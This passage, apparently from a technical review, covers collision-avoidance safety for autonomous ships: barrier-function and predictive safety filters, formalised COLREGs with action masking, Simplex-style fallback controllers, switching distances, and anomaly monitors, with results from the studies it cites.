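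Another assumption is that thrust and rudder commands change the ship's motion at once. Paine and colleagues chose this simple model because the mass and drag of other vessels cannot be known on board. It suits light craft, but the ship in the braking example needs 250 metres to stop and would violate the limit above almost as soon as the limit applied. For a heavy ship, $h$ has to account for the stopping distance.

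The filter was tested in simulation with hand-written planners rather than learned ones. The craft started around a 64-metre circle and all crossed to the opposite side at once. A pass within 10 metres counted as a near miss, and a pass within 3 metres counted as a collision.

| Method | Near misses per 100,000 encounters | Collisions per 100,000 encounters | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
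| COLREGs behaviours only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The filter prevented every collision, but craft that relied on it alone took many detours. Adding the traffic rules made journeys much shorter. The rules also prevented most of the remaining near misses, probably because craft that give way early seldom get close enough to need the filter.

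But the barrier did not prevent every near miss. With the filter alone, craft came within 10 metres of each other 174 times, although a radius of 15 metres should have prevented this. Paine and colleagues say that the filter sometimes has no valid solution, for example when craft start too close together or when wind and current push them closer. It then relaxes the constraints that cause the conflict, as the softened PSF does. The simulated disturbances were weak, at 1 to 2 centimetres per second.

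On the Charles River, three different uncrewed craft and a crewed boat repeated the exercise for about an hour. The crewed boat's driver deliberately ignored the traffic rules and drove as straight as possible to the other side. The uncrewed craft avoided the crewed boat and one another, although one made several sharp, inefficient turns when it had only the filter.

Gonzalez and colleagues put the same kind of filter behind their learned behaviours. In seven runs on the water with the filter set to keep the craft 13 metres apart, they passed within 8 metres of each other 21 times, including three passes within 4 metres. The networks did not cause this, since the craft came within 8 metres of each other 30 times in seven runs that used a hand-written search behaviour instead. The filter's model leaves out the river current, which may explain part of the problem. An engineer who needs a real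 separation of 8 metres on such a river would have to set the filter well above 13 metres.

### Barriers that account for braking and turning

A filter that forbids every course towards another ship can have no options left in heavy traffic. The velocity obstacle method rejects a velocity that would lead to a collision even if the collision is minutes away and the ship has plenty of room to turn. Zhang and colleagues designed a barrier function that permits such a velocity as long as the ship can still brake or turn in time to avoid the collision.

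In their settings, a boat that is not yet turning needs about 2.5 seconds to swing through 90 degrees. If it heads straight for a target ship at a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second, it covers about 3.8 metres before it has turned away. The barrier treats the approach as safe while the clearance exceeds this distance, and braking can extend the allowance.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the same learned policy in 1,600 simulated scenarios with three to ten target ships. The policy succeeded in 83.6% of runs without a filter, 88.0% with an older filter that combines barrier functions and velocity obstacles, and 93.6% with the new one. With ten target ships, when training had included at most six, the policy succeeded in 68.5% of runs with the older filter and 82.0% with the new one. The new filter took 3.4 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.9 for the older one.

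In one of the ten-ship encounters, a target ship approached from behind on the port side, and from 2.7 seconds into the run the older filter could not find any valid correction. The boat collided 1.2 seconds later. The new filter started correcting after 0.1 seconds, and the boat passed the ship at 2.25 metres, just outside the 2-metre collision limit.

These are dense encounters in a square only 32 metres wide, so the failure rates are weak evidence about open water. Still, about one run in 16 failed even though the new filter has a mathematical proof of safety. The proof covers one target ship that holds its course and speed. It also assumes that a safe command exists whenever the barrier function is positive, and that the function is still positive after each update of the tracks. These last two conditions are the hardest to ensure. With several target ships, there may be a safe command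 for each ship but no single command that is safe for all of them, and the filter then has to soften its constraints. The filter also barely improved compliance with the traffic rules, which rose from 49% to 52% of the encounters that Zhang and colleagues scored.

Other researchers build the barrier from the ship's turning circle, the path it follows with the rudder hard over. Lee, Park and Kim proposed this in 2025 for vehicles that cannot move sideways, and *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies it to planning whole trajectories. This approach suits large ships, which can often turn away from danger in less distance than they need to stop.

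### Choosing from a list of manoeuvres

Scenario-based MPC chooses a command from a short list instead of running an open-ended search. The controller simulates a set of alternative courses and speeds, scores each for hazard, rule compliance and deviation from the planned route, and picks the best. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro published the marine version in 2016 and showed in simulation that it could find collision-free paths. The method doesn't need a special solver, and an engineer can inspect every option and its score. But it may miss a safe manoeuvre between two options, and it has no terminal set to cover the time after the simulation ends.

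*The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes an early full-scale trial of a related method, held in the Trondheimsfjord in October 2017. The trial tested the algorithm in four scenarios against a converted lifeboat that held a constant course at about 5 knots. A radar tracker supplied the lifeboat's position, and the algorithm passed its chosen speed and course to a conventional controller.

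Both methods are planners, but a designer could turn either into a filter for a learned planner by adding that planner's proposed course to the list. A risk model could similarly compare the learned planner's routes with alternatives. The filter would best suit planners that output headings, such as *Sim2Sea*. Because the simulation can cover several minutes, such a filter could respond to the ferry in the narrow channel long before a PSF with a 25-second horizon does.

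## How can a planner be held to the collision regulations?

A safety filter keeps the ship away from obstacles, but the crews of other ships also need to predict the ship's movements, and they use the COLREGs to do so. Suppose two ships meet nearly head-on, and the own ship could clear the other with a slight turn to port. A filter that looks for the smallest correction could choose that turn. The officer on the other ship expects both vessels to turn to starboard, as the rules require, and does so, which puts the two ships on course for the same water.

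*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes encounters between two vessels whose predictions matched. Both ran the same conventional planner, which forecasts the other vessel's response. In crossings, the give-way vessel planned most of the manoeuvre and predicted that the stand-on vessel would keep its course, while the stand-on vessel predicted that the other would pass behind it. They completed ten crossings and ten head-on encounters without a collision or a rule violation. However, each vessel only had to predict another running the same planner.

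A planner that avoids collisions doesn't necessarily follow the COLREGs. The barrier filter by Zhang and colleagues, for example, prevented many collisions but barely improved rule compliance. The IMO's new code for MASS requires autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs, as Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*.

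### Rewards, checks and masks

A designer can reward a learned planner for compliance, check each of its plans against the rules, or let it choose only among compliant actions.

The usual method is to train the planner with rewards that penalize breaking the rules. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, cite a series of such planners, most of them trained among ships that never react. But a penalty discourages breaking a rule without preventing it. If reaching the goal earns 50 points and a collision loses 50, a policy that raises arrivals by five percentage points and collisions by four still scores higher.

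A check can enforce the rules strictly if it can reject a plan, as the independent route check described earlier can. The planner then has to produce another plan, and it may have none that complies.

Action masking checks each possible action and removes those that fail before the policy chooses. The velocity obstacle mask in *Sim2Sea* tests for collisions but not for compliance with the collision regulations. Krasowski and Althoff built a mask from those regulations in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*.

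### The rules in temporal logic

A program can test a rule only if the rule has exact conditions and time limits. Krasowski and Althoff wrote theirs in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. Their rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is, with their time settings filled in,

$$G\bigl(\text{persistent crossing} \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,130\,\text{s}]}(\text{starboard turn}) \wedge F_{[60\,\text{s},\,200\,\text{s}]}(\neg\,\text{collision possible})\bigr)$$

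$G$ means "at all times" and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment between $a$ and $b$". So whenever a crossing encounter persists, the ship must turn to starboard within 130 seconds, and the risk of collision must be gone at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds later.

Each phrase in the formula is a predicate, a test that is either true or false. "Starboard turn" means a course change of at least 20 degrees. "Persistent crossing" means the encounter would last at least 60 seconds if both ships held their course and speed. "Collision possible" is true if the two ships, on their present courses, would pass within three target-ship lengths of each other and are close enough to meet within 420 seconds. The check also covers own-ship speeds up to 1 metre per second above and below the present speed.

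The full set has five active rules. A sixth, on safe speed, holds automatically because the simulated ship can't exceed its speed limit.

| Situation | What the own ship must do | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the danger is over | Highest |
| Crossing, target to starboard | Turn at least 20 degrees to starboard | Middle |
| Head-on | Turn at least 20 degrees to starboard | Middle |
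| Overtaking the target | Turn at least 20 degrees to either side | Middle |
| Stand-on | Hold course and speed | Lowest |

The emergency rule covers a target ship that fails to do its part, so a straight-line forecast would be useless. Krasowski and Althoff use set-based prediction instead, which computes every position the target could reach within given limits on speed and acceleration. Their limits are 10 metres per second and 0.045 metres per second squared. After 180 seconds, the target could be up to

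$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.045 \times 180^2 = 729 \text{ metres}$$

from where its present course would take it. The program adds the size of the hull, turned in any direction the target could be facing. If the own ship would enter this area within 180 seconds by holding its course and speed, there is an emergency.

A statechart, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them, tracks which rule applies. It has one state for open water where no rule applies, four for the encounter rules and one for emergencies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that two encounter rules can never apply at once with only one target ship.

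### A crossing encounter, step by step

Suppose the own ship is the 175-metre container ship from the simulations, heading north at 6 metres per second. A target ship of the same length is 2,500 metres east and 2,500 metres north of it, heading west at the same speed. Until now no rule has applied, and the policy could choose any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates.

The ships would collide in 417 seconds, within the 420-second limit, so "collision possible" becomes true. The target is to starboard and the encounter will last, so the statechart moves to the crossing state.

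The program now looks for manoeuvres that satisfy the rule, building them from 40-second segments. The first segment must turn the ship at least 20 degrees to starboard. Only the two fastest turning rates do this, turning it 27 and 41 degrees. For each turn, the program checks that the hulls stay clear of each other, with extra space around the target, and that no collision is possible afterwards. If neither turn passed, the program would add segments that continue the turn or run straight, up to a total of 200 seconds.

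Both turns meet the rule here, which requires the ships to pass at least 525 metres apart. The smaller turn would leave about 800 metres between them and the larger about 1,180 metres. Leaving aside changes of speed, the mask hides every option except these two turns, and the policy picks one.

The choice between the smaller and the wider turn still matters. If the own ship held its new course after the smaller turn, the statechart would switch to the emergency state about three minutes before the closest approach, even if the target did nothing unusual. In that time, a target that turned back could cover 729 metres, and half its length would close the rest of the gap. The wider turn avoids the switch to the emergency state. Training therefore favours the wider turn, because each step under emergency control deducts half a point from the policy's reward.

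Once no collision is possible, the statechart removes the mask. The policy can then turn the ship back too soon and start a second crossing encounter, in which it would have to give way again. Rule 8 requires a ship to check the effect of its manoeuvre until the other vessel is finally past and clear.

In an emergency, the mask leaves the planner only one action, which hands the ship to a hand-written controller. The controller normally steers for a point behind the target's stern. If the ships are nearly bow to bow, it first turns 90 degrees, and if the target is approaching from almost directly astern, it speeds up.

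### How the masked policy performed

Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 encounters between two ships on a collision course, in which the target ship kept a nearly constant course and speed. They trained on 70% of the encounters and tested on the rest, using PPO to train ten policies of each of three types. The plain policies had no information about the rules, the rule-rewarded policies had a penalty that Meyer's group introduced in 2020, and the masked policies had both that penalty and the mask. They also tried adding the mask to the first two types after training.

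| Policy | Goals reached | Collisions | Rule violations per run | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-rewarded | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Plain, mask added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule-rewarded, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Masked from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

The reward made little difference to rule violations, which is strong evidence against relying on it alone. The exact counts are harder to interpret because a missed give-way manoeuvre counts as one violation, whereas a stand-on ship that fails to hold its course adds one for every 10-second step in which it does so.

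The policies were expected to have zero violations, because the test scored them against the same formal rules that the mask enforces. Any violation would have meant a fault in the program or the proof. The mask doesn't guarantee zero collisions, so that result is evidence of safety, but with 600 different test encounters, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

Adding the mask after training cut the share of goals reached by about half, probably because it led the policies into situations they had rarely encountered in training. The policy trained with the mask reached almost as large a share of goals as the plain one. But Krasowski and Althoff did not test that policy without the mask, so it may depend on the mask as heavily as some of Vaaler's planners depended on their filter.

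They also tested all the policies on 49 encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast. The masked policy again had no collisions or violations and reached 78% of its goals, against 85% for the rule-rewarded one. These encounters were easier. Each type of unmasked policy collided in only two of 490 runs (0.41%), so this test provides little evidence of how many collisions the mask prevents.

### What the proof covers

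The first of two theorems shows that the statechart applies the formal rules in the right order of priority. The second shows that a policy restricted to the masked actions obeys those rules. Both rest on these assumptions:

- The ships are on the open sea, with no fixed obstacles, traffic lanes or signs.
- There is one target ship, and both ships are power-driven.
- The own ship moves exactly as a simple model predicts, turning at the ordered rate at once and without drifting.
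- The own ship knows the target's position, course and speed without error.
- No collision rule applies at the start.

To detect an emergency, the theorems allow the target to move in any way within the limits on speed and acceleration. To approve a give-way manoeuvre, they assume the target holds its course and speed. If the target turns towards the own ship instead, the approved manoeuvre may not remove the risk in time, and only the emergency controller is left.

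Neither theorem rules out a collision. The COLREGs don't define what it means to minimise risk in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff had no specification to verify their controller against. They also did not prove that a compliant manoeuvre always exists. They tuned the distances and times by hand so that the ship normally detects an encounter early enough, and left a proof of this for future work.

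### What others have built on it

Müller and colleagues keep the give-way rules but do not use the mask. They train the policy on encounters in which a search program has made it break the rules, and they report more consistent compliance than with ordinary training. The other ship in these encounters must obey the rules, so any violation is the policy's fault. A policy trained this way may need a mask less often, but without one nothing blocks a violation, which is also the weakness of using rewards.

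*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption of perfect knowledge. It uses signal temporal logic (STL), which gives each requirement a robustness value that is positive if a run satisfies the requirement and grows with the margin. The program predicts a region that should contain the target ship, then finds the lowest and highest robustness in that region. If both are positive, the condition holds. If they have opposite signs, the result is undefined, and the designer decides whether the ship should act on a possible encounter or wait for a certain one.

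The region comes from 1,500 simulated runs, and another 1,500 showed with near certainty that it would contain at least 95.9% of future runs. It is tighter than a region that covers every movement a ship could physically make, but it leaves out up to about 4% of movements. It also holds only if the target ship behaves like the one in the simulations, and nobody has such data for most target ships at sea.

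In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two model ships in a wave basin, running 40 encounters with it and 40 with each of two other monitors. A 1-metre tugboat with a conventional controller turned to starboard whenever its monitor detected an encounter with a 2.6-metre drillship. With the new method, the tugboat detected every encounter and never collided. With ordinary signal temporal logic (STL), which follows a single predicted track, it collided five times. With a simple monitor based on time to closest point of approach (TCPA), it collided once and failed to detect one encounter.

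The comparison with ordinary STL is convincing, but the new method's result differs from the TCPA monitor's by only one encounter. According to the paper's discussion, the new method consistently gives earlier detection than both alternatives, but in the paper's table the TCPA monitor reacts earlier on average in three of the four conditions.

None of these studies has put a masked learned planner on the water.

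### Ships with conflicting duties

The mask fails when a third ship gives the own ship a second, conflicting duty. Suppose one ship is overtaking the own ship while another crosses from starboard. The stand-on rule permits only the present course, and the crossing rule permits only a turn of at least 20 degrees. No action satisfies both rules, so the mask blocks every action. Krasowski and Althoff restrict their method to two ships for this reason and argue that regulators must extend the COLREGs before anyone can prove compliance in heavier traffic.

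Lercher and colleagues propose a method that can be used without waiting for new rules. They treat the encounter as a game in which each ship picks a trajectory from a list. A solution is an equilibrium, meaning that no ship could get a better outcome by changing only its own trajectory. They rank outcomes by the law, putting collision avoidance first and the duties to give way and to stand on below it, with neither duty ranked above the other. Fuel and time matter only when the legal result is the same.

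No ships collided in seven simulated encounters between two to four ships. In one encounter, three ships each had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, so each gave way as required but failed to stand on.

The method then checks whether each violation was forced, meaning that the ship could not have followed the rule more closely without doing worse on another rule that ranks above it or is unranked relative to it. All the violations in the seven encounters were forced by this standard. The standard is lenient because it can excuse a ship for not giving way if giving way would have broken a duty to stand on. A regulator could tighten it by ranking giving way above standing on, as many existing planners do.

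In the game, each vessel commits to a whole trajectory before the encounter begins, and the vessels exchange proposals until they agree. A crewed freighter would not do either of these things. The program checked every combination of trajectories, including all 164,934 in the largest encounter. The ranking could still help a masked planner, which could drop the lowest-ranked rule whenever no action satisfies all the rules.

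### When the stand-on ship must act

Rule 17 requires the stand-on ship to hold its course and speed at first. It may act once the other ship is clearly not giving way, and it must act once the other ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. If it turns too early, it may turn into the other ship's late manoeuvre, and if it waits too long, it has no room left to avoid the collision.

Krasowski and Althoff reduce this to a single switch from the stand-on state to the emergency state. For two ships crossing at 6 metres per second, the switch happens when they are roughly 2.3 kilometres apart, about four and a half minutes before they would collide. This is early for an emergency because set-based prediction allows for the worst the target could do. The early switch leaves the give-way ship only about two and a half minutes to act after the encounter begins.

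The emergency manoeuvre may also be wrong. If the other ship comes from port, steering behind its stern means turning to port. Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing should avoid turning to port if it can, because the other ship may finally be turning to starboard. The formal rules omit this instruction.

*Integrating rule awareness and semantic reasoning in collision-free vessel path planning* (Kougiatsos, Dhyani and Reppa, 2026) uses a simpler trigger in a conventional planner. The stand-on ship switches to an "emergency give-way" role when the other vessel comes within a fixed distance. An engineer can check this easily, but a fixed distance gives less warning of a fast ship than of a slow one.

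### Channels, shoals and local rules

In the narrow-channel encounter described earlier, the fallback controller slows the ship so that it passes behind the ferry. Rule 8 allows a ship to avoid a collision by slowing down. But the manoeuvre violates the formal rules of Krasowski and Althoff, which require a ship giving way in a crossing to turn at least 20 degrees to starboard. In a channel, that turn might run the ship aground.

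Conventional planners have gone further than learned ones. The planner by Kougiatsos and colleagues stores traffic rules and waterway data in a database and uses the ship's satellite position to select those that apply. This matters in the Netherlands, where a vessel on the starboard side of an inland fairway has priority over a crossing vessel that is not on that side. A ship approaching from port can therefore have priority on a Dutch canal even though it would have to give way at sea.

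The planner was tested on a simulated pusher and barge, about 100 metres long, that passed from coastal water into a waterway 750 metres wide and met other vessels in both. In the head-on scenario, the pusher and barge kept the required distance from both vessels they met. The planner must keep the ship at least 150 metres from either bank. This prevents grounding but doesn't by itself keep the ship close to the starboard edge, which Rule 9 of the COLREGs requires. The planner also doesn't take the ships' speeds into account.

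Enevoldsen (2023), in *Informed Sampling-based Collision and Grounding Avoidance for Autonomous Marine Crafts*, plans directly on electronic charts. The sampling search rejects routes that enter shallow water or a zone around another ship. The shape of this zone steers the search towards routes that comply with Rules 8 and 13 to 17. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), supported by the American Bureau of Shipping, also treats collision and grounding together.

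A learned planner could use the same data if its mask checked depth as well as the traffic rules. The mask would then rule out every action more often, so the planner would need a compliant way to slow down or stop.

### Good seamanship

Some parts of the COLREGs have no obvious formal version. Rule 2, for example, calls for the ordinary practice of seamen and allows ships to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, lists interpreting and formalising the COLREGs as a continuing challenge.

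Even the terms researchers have formalised depend on numbers the law doesn't contain. Krasowski and Althoff count an encounter as head-on if the other ship is within 5 degrees of the bow, while Dietrich and colleagues allow 10. Suppose a ship approaches 8 degrees off the port bow, on a course 8 degrees from the exact opposite of the own ship's. The own ship must hold its course under the first definition but turn to starboard under the second. A planner could be proven to comply with either definition and still surprise the other crew. Under Rule 14, an officer who is in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on, and an "undefined" result from the STL monitor would be a natural way to represent that doubt.

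Enevoldsen tries to capture good seamanship by using AIS records to estimate where ships of a given draught usually sail. His planner favours those routes, which should capture local habits, such as the side of a bank on which deep ships pass. This is less likely to help in a rare encounter, because the records contain few examples and don't show whether a decision was good or lucky.

### Leaving the hard cases to a person

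One reply to all these cases is for software to recognise them and leave the decision to a person. The COLREGs rely on human judgment, and a court would probably judge a disputed manoeuvre by what a competent officer would have done. Murray and colleagues propose a navigation system that calls the control centre when its data are poor. Such a system could also call when two duties conflict or when no action passes the mask. Formal rules are well suited to this because a program can detect a conflict between duties even if it can't resolve it.

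This works only if the operator has enough time to respond. In the open-sea crossing above, the ship detects the encounter almost seven minutes before the collision, which is probably enough for an alert operator to look at the traffic and choose. In the narrow channel, the ship would reach the shoal in 50 seconds. Conflicting duties are most likely in crowded water, where an operator has the least time, so the ship still needs a manoeuvre that it can carry out without the operator's answer.

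## When should the ship stop trusting its planner?

A ship that cannot wait for its operator needs a second controller on board and a rule for switching to it. Control engineers developed such a scheme, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that they could try new control software on a running system without endangering it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for keeping learned systems safe in operation.

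### The Simplex design

Simplex has three parts. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a verified baseline controller can replace it. A decision module, also verified, tests a switching condition at every step and picks one of the two controllers. On a ship, the advanced controller would be the learned planner, the baseline would be the fallback controller, and the decision module would be part of the supervisor.

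*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts safety filters, which can correct a command gradually, with Simplex, which switches entirely to a fallback controller. Switching is cruder, but the safety proof covers only the fallback controller and the decision module, so engineers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof.

In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues added a verified fallback controller to a one-fifth-scale road vehicle. The vehicle's main planner combined progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles in one score, so it sometimes gave up safety margin for speed. In demanding simulations, the fallback controller significantly reduced collisions. The closest equivalent at sea is the emergency controller that Krasowski and Althoff added as a backup to their action mask, but they did not prove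 that it always avoids a collision.

### The last safe moment to switch

The proof holds only if the fallback controller takes over in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For a small rover whose fallback controller only brakes, that region contains every state in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller before the planner's next command would take the rover out of the region.

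A ship also covers some distance before the fallback controller has any effect. Suppose the ship is heading for a shoal at speed $v$, and the fallback controller would turn it away. The supervisor must switch while the measured distance to the shoal is still at least

$$D_{\text{switch}} = v\,(t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}) + L + d_{\text{safe}}$$

The four times are the age of the sensor data, the longest gap between checks, the time to compute a decision, and the time until the ship responds to the rudder. $L$ is the distance the ship covers towards the shoal while it turns through 90 degrees, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the clearance to keep.

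Take a ship at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, with these assumed values. The sensor data are 2 seconds old, the supervisor checks every second and takes another second to decide, and the ship needs 6 seconds to start turning. It then follows a circle with a radius of 200 metres, and the required clearance is 100 metres. The delays use up 50 metres, so

$$D_{\text{switch}} = 50 + 200 + 100 = 350 \text{ metres}$$

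Control must pass from the planner at least 70 seconds before the ship would reach the shoal. If the ship is more heavily loaded than the designers assumed and its turning radius is 260 metres, this rule leaves only 40 metres of clearance.

In a channel with no room to turn, the fallback controller has to stop the ship. With the deceleration used earlier, 0.05 metres per second squared, stopping takes 250 metres and the switching distance grows to 400 metres. At 10 metres per second, the stopping distance quadruples and the switching distance becomes 1,200 metres. The supervisor therefore needs data on which escape manoeuvres are available at each point on the route, because a single switching distance would be wrong for most points.

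An oncoming ship needs more room because it keeps moving during the turn. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a rule for two drones that approach each other head-on. The drone's planner may stay in control while the gap between them is greater than

$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

$D$ is the required separation, $V_{\max}$ the top speed of each drone, $\tau$ the longest time between checks, and $A$ the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by $D$. In another example, where one drone follows another, the proof revealed a maximum time between the monitor's checks, which the designers had to add to the requirements.

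The same reasoning gives a switching distance for the ship. If a target ship approaches head-on at 5 metres per second, the two close by 100 metres during the 10-second delay. The own ship must then turn 60 degrees and needs 42 seconds to get 100 metres to one side, moving 173 metres forward while the target ship covers 209 metres. Adding these three distances to the 100-metre clearance gives a switching distance of about 580 metres. This ignores the length of the hulls and assumes that the target ship holds its course.

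### Why looking ahead is not enough

A simpler switching rule is to simulate the planner for a fixed time and switch if the simulation ends in an accident. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies a careful version to road vehicles. The program computes every position the vehicle could reach and switches if that area touches an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach.

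*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a rule does not guarantee safety if it checks the planner's command by simulating only a fixed time ahead. In its three-state counterexample, the planner's command leads from the first state to the second, which is safe, so the rule allows it. But from the second state, both the planner and the backup controller lead to the third, which is an accident. A longer simulation would catch this case, but the path to the accident can always be made longer than the simulation.

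A safety filter without a terminal set has the same weakness. On the ship near the shoal, a supervisor that simulated the planner 40 seconds ahead would cover only the next 200 metres of the course. The delays and the turn together take 250 metres, so the fallback controller would take over too late.

The supervisor should allow the planner's next command only if the fallback controller could still save the ship afterward. Otherwise, the fallback controller should take over. Miller and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the ship safe if it starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can save it. The ship then stays in recoverable states, because the planner's allowed commands and the fallback controller's commands all lead to other recoverable states.

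They also simulated vehicles and aircraft that follow a leader at close range, and found that the simpler rules often broke the separation limit. However, the safe rule takes control from the planner even in states that the planner would have left safely by itself, and the recoverable region can be hard to calculate.

To reduce this drawback, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to switch between the controllers. They set the penalty for an accident high enough that the best possible policy is always safe, if a safe policy exists. The trained networks had no violations in the reported tests and usually left the untrusted controller in charge for longer. However, training may not find that policy, so the case for any particular network's safety rests on its test results.

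### Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex

In the original design, the fallback controller kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced one. Phan and colleagues made the return to the advanced controller automatic and used the time before it for retraining. While the fallback controller drives, the neural network runs in shadow mode, computing commands that the system does not carry out. A one-step simulation tests each command, and the network receives a large penalty for any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

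In tests on a simulated rover among twelve fixed obstacles, the fallback controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Before retraining, the network by itself issued an unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it issued an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Retraining at sea would be harder to justify, because the network that regained control would no longer be the one that engineers had tested. Even without retraining, the supervisor can use shadow mode to check the planner's proposals before handing back control.

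*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* removes a different requirement, that somebody verify the fallback controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with a check at every step:

1. The planner proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller adds a sequence of commands that should lead to a state in which the system can stay safe indefinitely.
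3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

The predictive safety filter reuses its previous plan in much the same way, but here any two controllers can produce the plan. The system stays safe whatever they propose, as long as it starts with a safe stored sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one.

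In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected the proposed commands ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In another, three F-16 aircraft used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. They came within 175 feet of each other without the module and within 1,602 feet with it, where the required minimum was 1,500 feet.

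In both simulations, the module checked the planned movements of every craft together. A ship's module would not have that advantage and would have to allow for whatever the target ships might do. It would also need a final state that remains safe indefinitely. For a car or a ground robot, that can be a standstill, but such a state is much harder to find at sea, as discussed below.

### What should trigger the switch

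The recoverable region covers hazards that the ship has detected and can simulate. A supervisor also needs triggers for cases where the planner or its data may be wrong in ways that no simulation shows.

A missed deadline is the easiest planner failure to detect. An independent timer can detect that no new plan has arrived without evaluating any plan's contents, and it works even if the planner's computer has crashed. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in one does not also stop the decision module.

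Many limits of the ODD are also easy to check because they apply to quantities the ship already measures, such as wind speed, wave height, visibility, position, or the number of ships within a few miles. The check is only as reliable as the sensor behind it, and it should also respond to trends, since a supervisor that reacts only after visibility has fallen below the limit leaves less time for the handover.

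Unfamiliar inputs are harder to guard against. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) notes that a list of measured limits cannot fully describe a learned model's region of competence, because that region is implicit in the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to recognise data that differ from the training data. The detector in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) gives advance warning by using one network to predict the vessel's motion over the next 60 seconds. A second network, trained to reproduce normal motion, then reconstructs the prediction, and a large error means that the motion is abnormal.

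They tested it on five simulated vessels, two of them underwater vehicles, with disturbances such as sensor noise, rudder errors and sudden currents. The best scores reached 99% on two measures. The first is the chance that the detector rates an abnormal state as more suspicious than a normal one. The second, as researchers usually define it, is the share of abnormal states the detector catches when set to accept 95% of normal ones. At that setting, a detector that checks once a second would flag about 180 normal states an hour. A supervisor could wait for several flags in a row before acting, but the ship may need that time for the turn.

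The detector also looks only at how the vessel moves, so a ship sailing smoothly towards a tug and its barge would look normal even if its systems had not recognised the towline between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, treats such detection as only one part of monitoring. It says a monitor must recognise gradual shifts in the data as well as single odd inputs, and also check that the assumptions in the safety argument still hold.

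Christensen and colleagues address hazards that a ship can recognise only by understanding what a scene means. A system that only measures distance treats a diver's flag as a small, harmless object, but the flag signals that there are people in the water. In their design, a fast monitor compares camera images with earlier experience. If something looks unusual, it calls a slower vision-language model, which interprets images and text. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. The evidence for the fast monitor comes from a small experiment, which is a weakness because the slower model never runs if the monitor misses the anomaly.

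A supervisor can estimate the planner's uncertainty by running several separately trained networks and comparing their outputs. Wide disagreement is a good reason to switch away from the planner, but agreement is weaker evidence for trusting it, because networks trained in the same simulator can make the same mistake.

The other two triggers, the number of corrections by the safety layer and a risk index above its limit, come from components around the planner. The supervisor can count corrections exactly, but the count may rise too late because the predictive safety filter by Vaaler and colleagues intervenes only when the ship is already close to danger. The risk index gives earlier warning, but its limit is arbitrary until somebody calibrates the risk model. Both triggers work better as reasons to slow down and alert the operator, and then to switch away from the planner completely if they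 persist.

Adding triggers also adds false alarms. If each of five independent triggers gives a false alarm once in 100 hours, the ship will switch away from its planner unnecessarily about once every 20 hours. That rate is tolerable only if the fallback is safe enough to use routinely.

### Degraded states and fallback states

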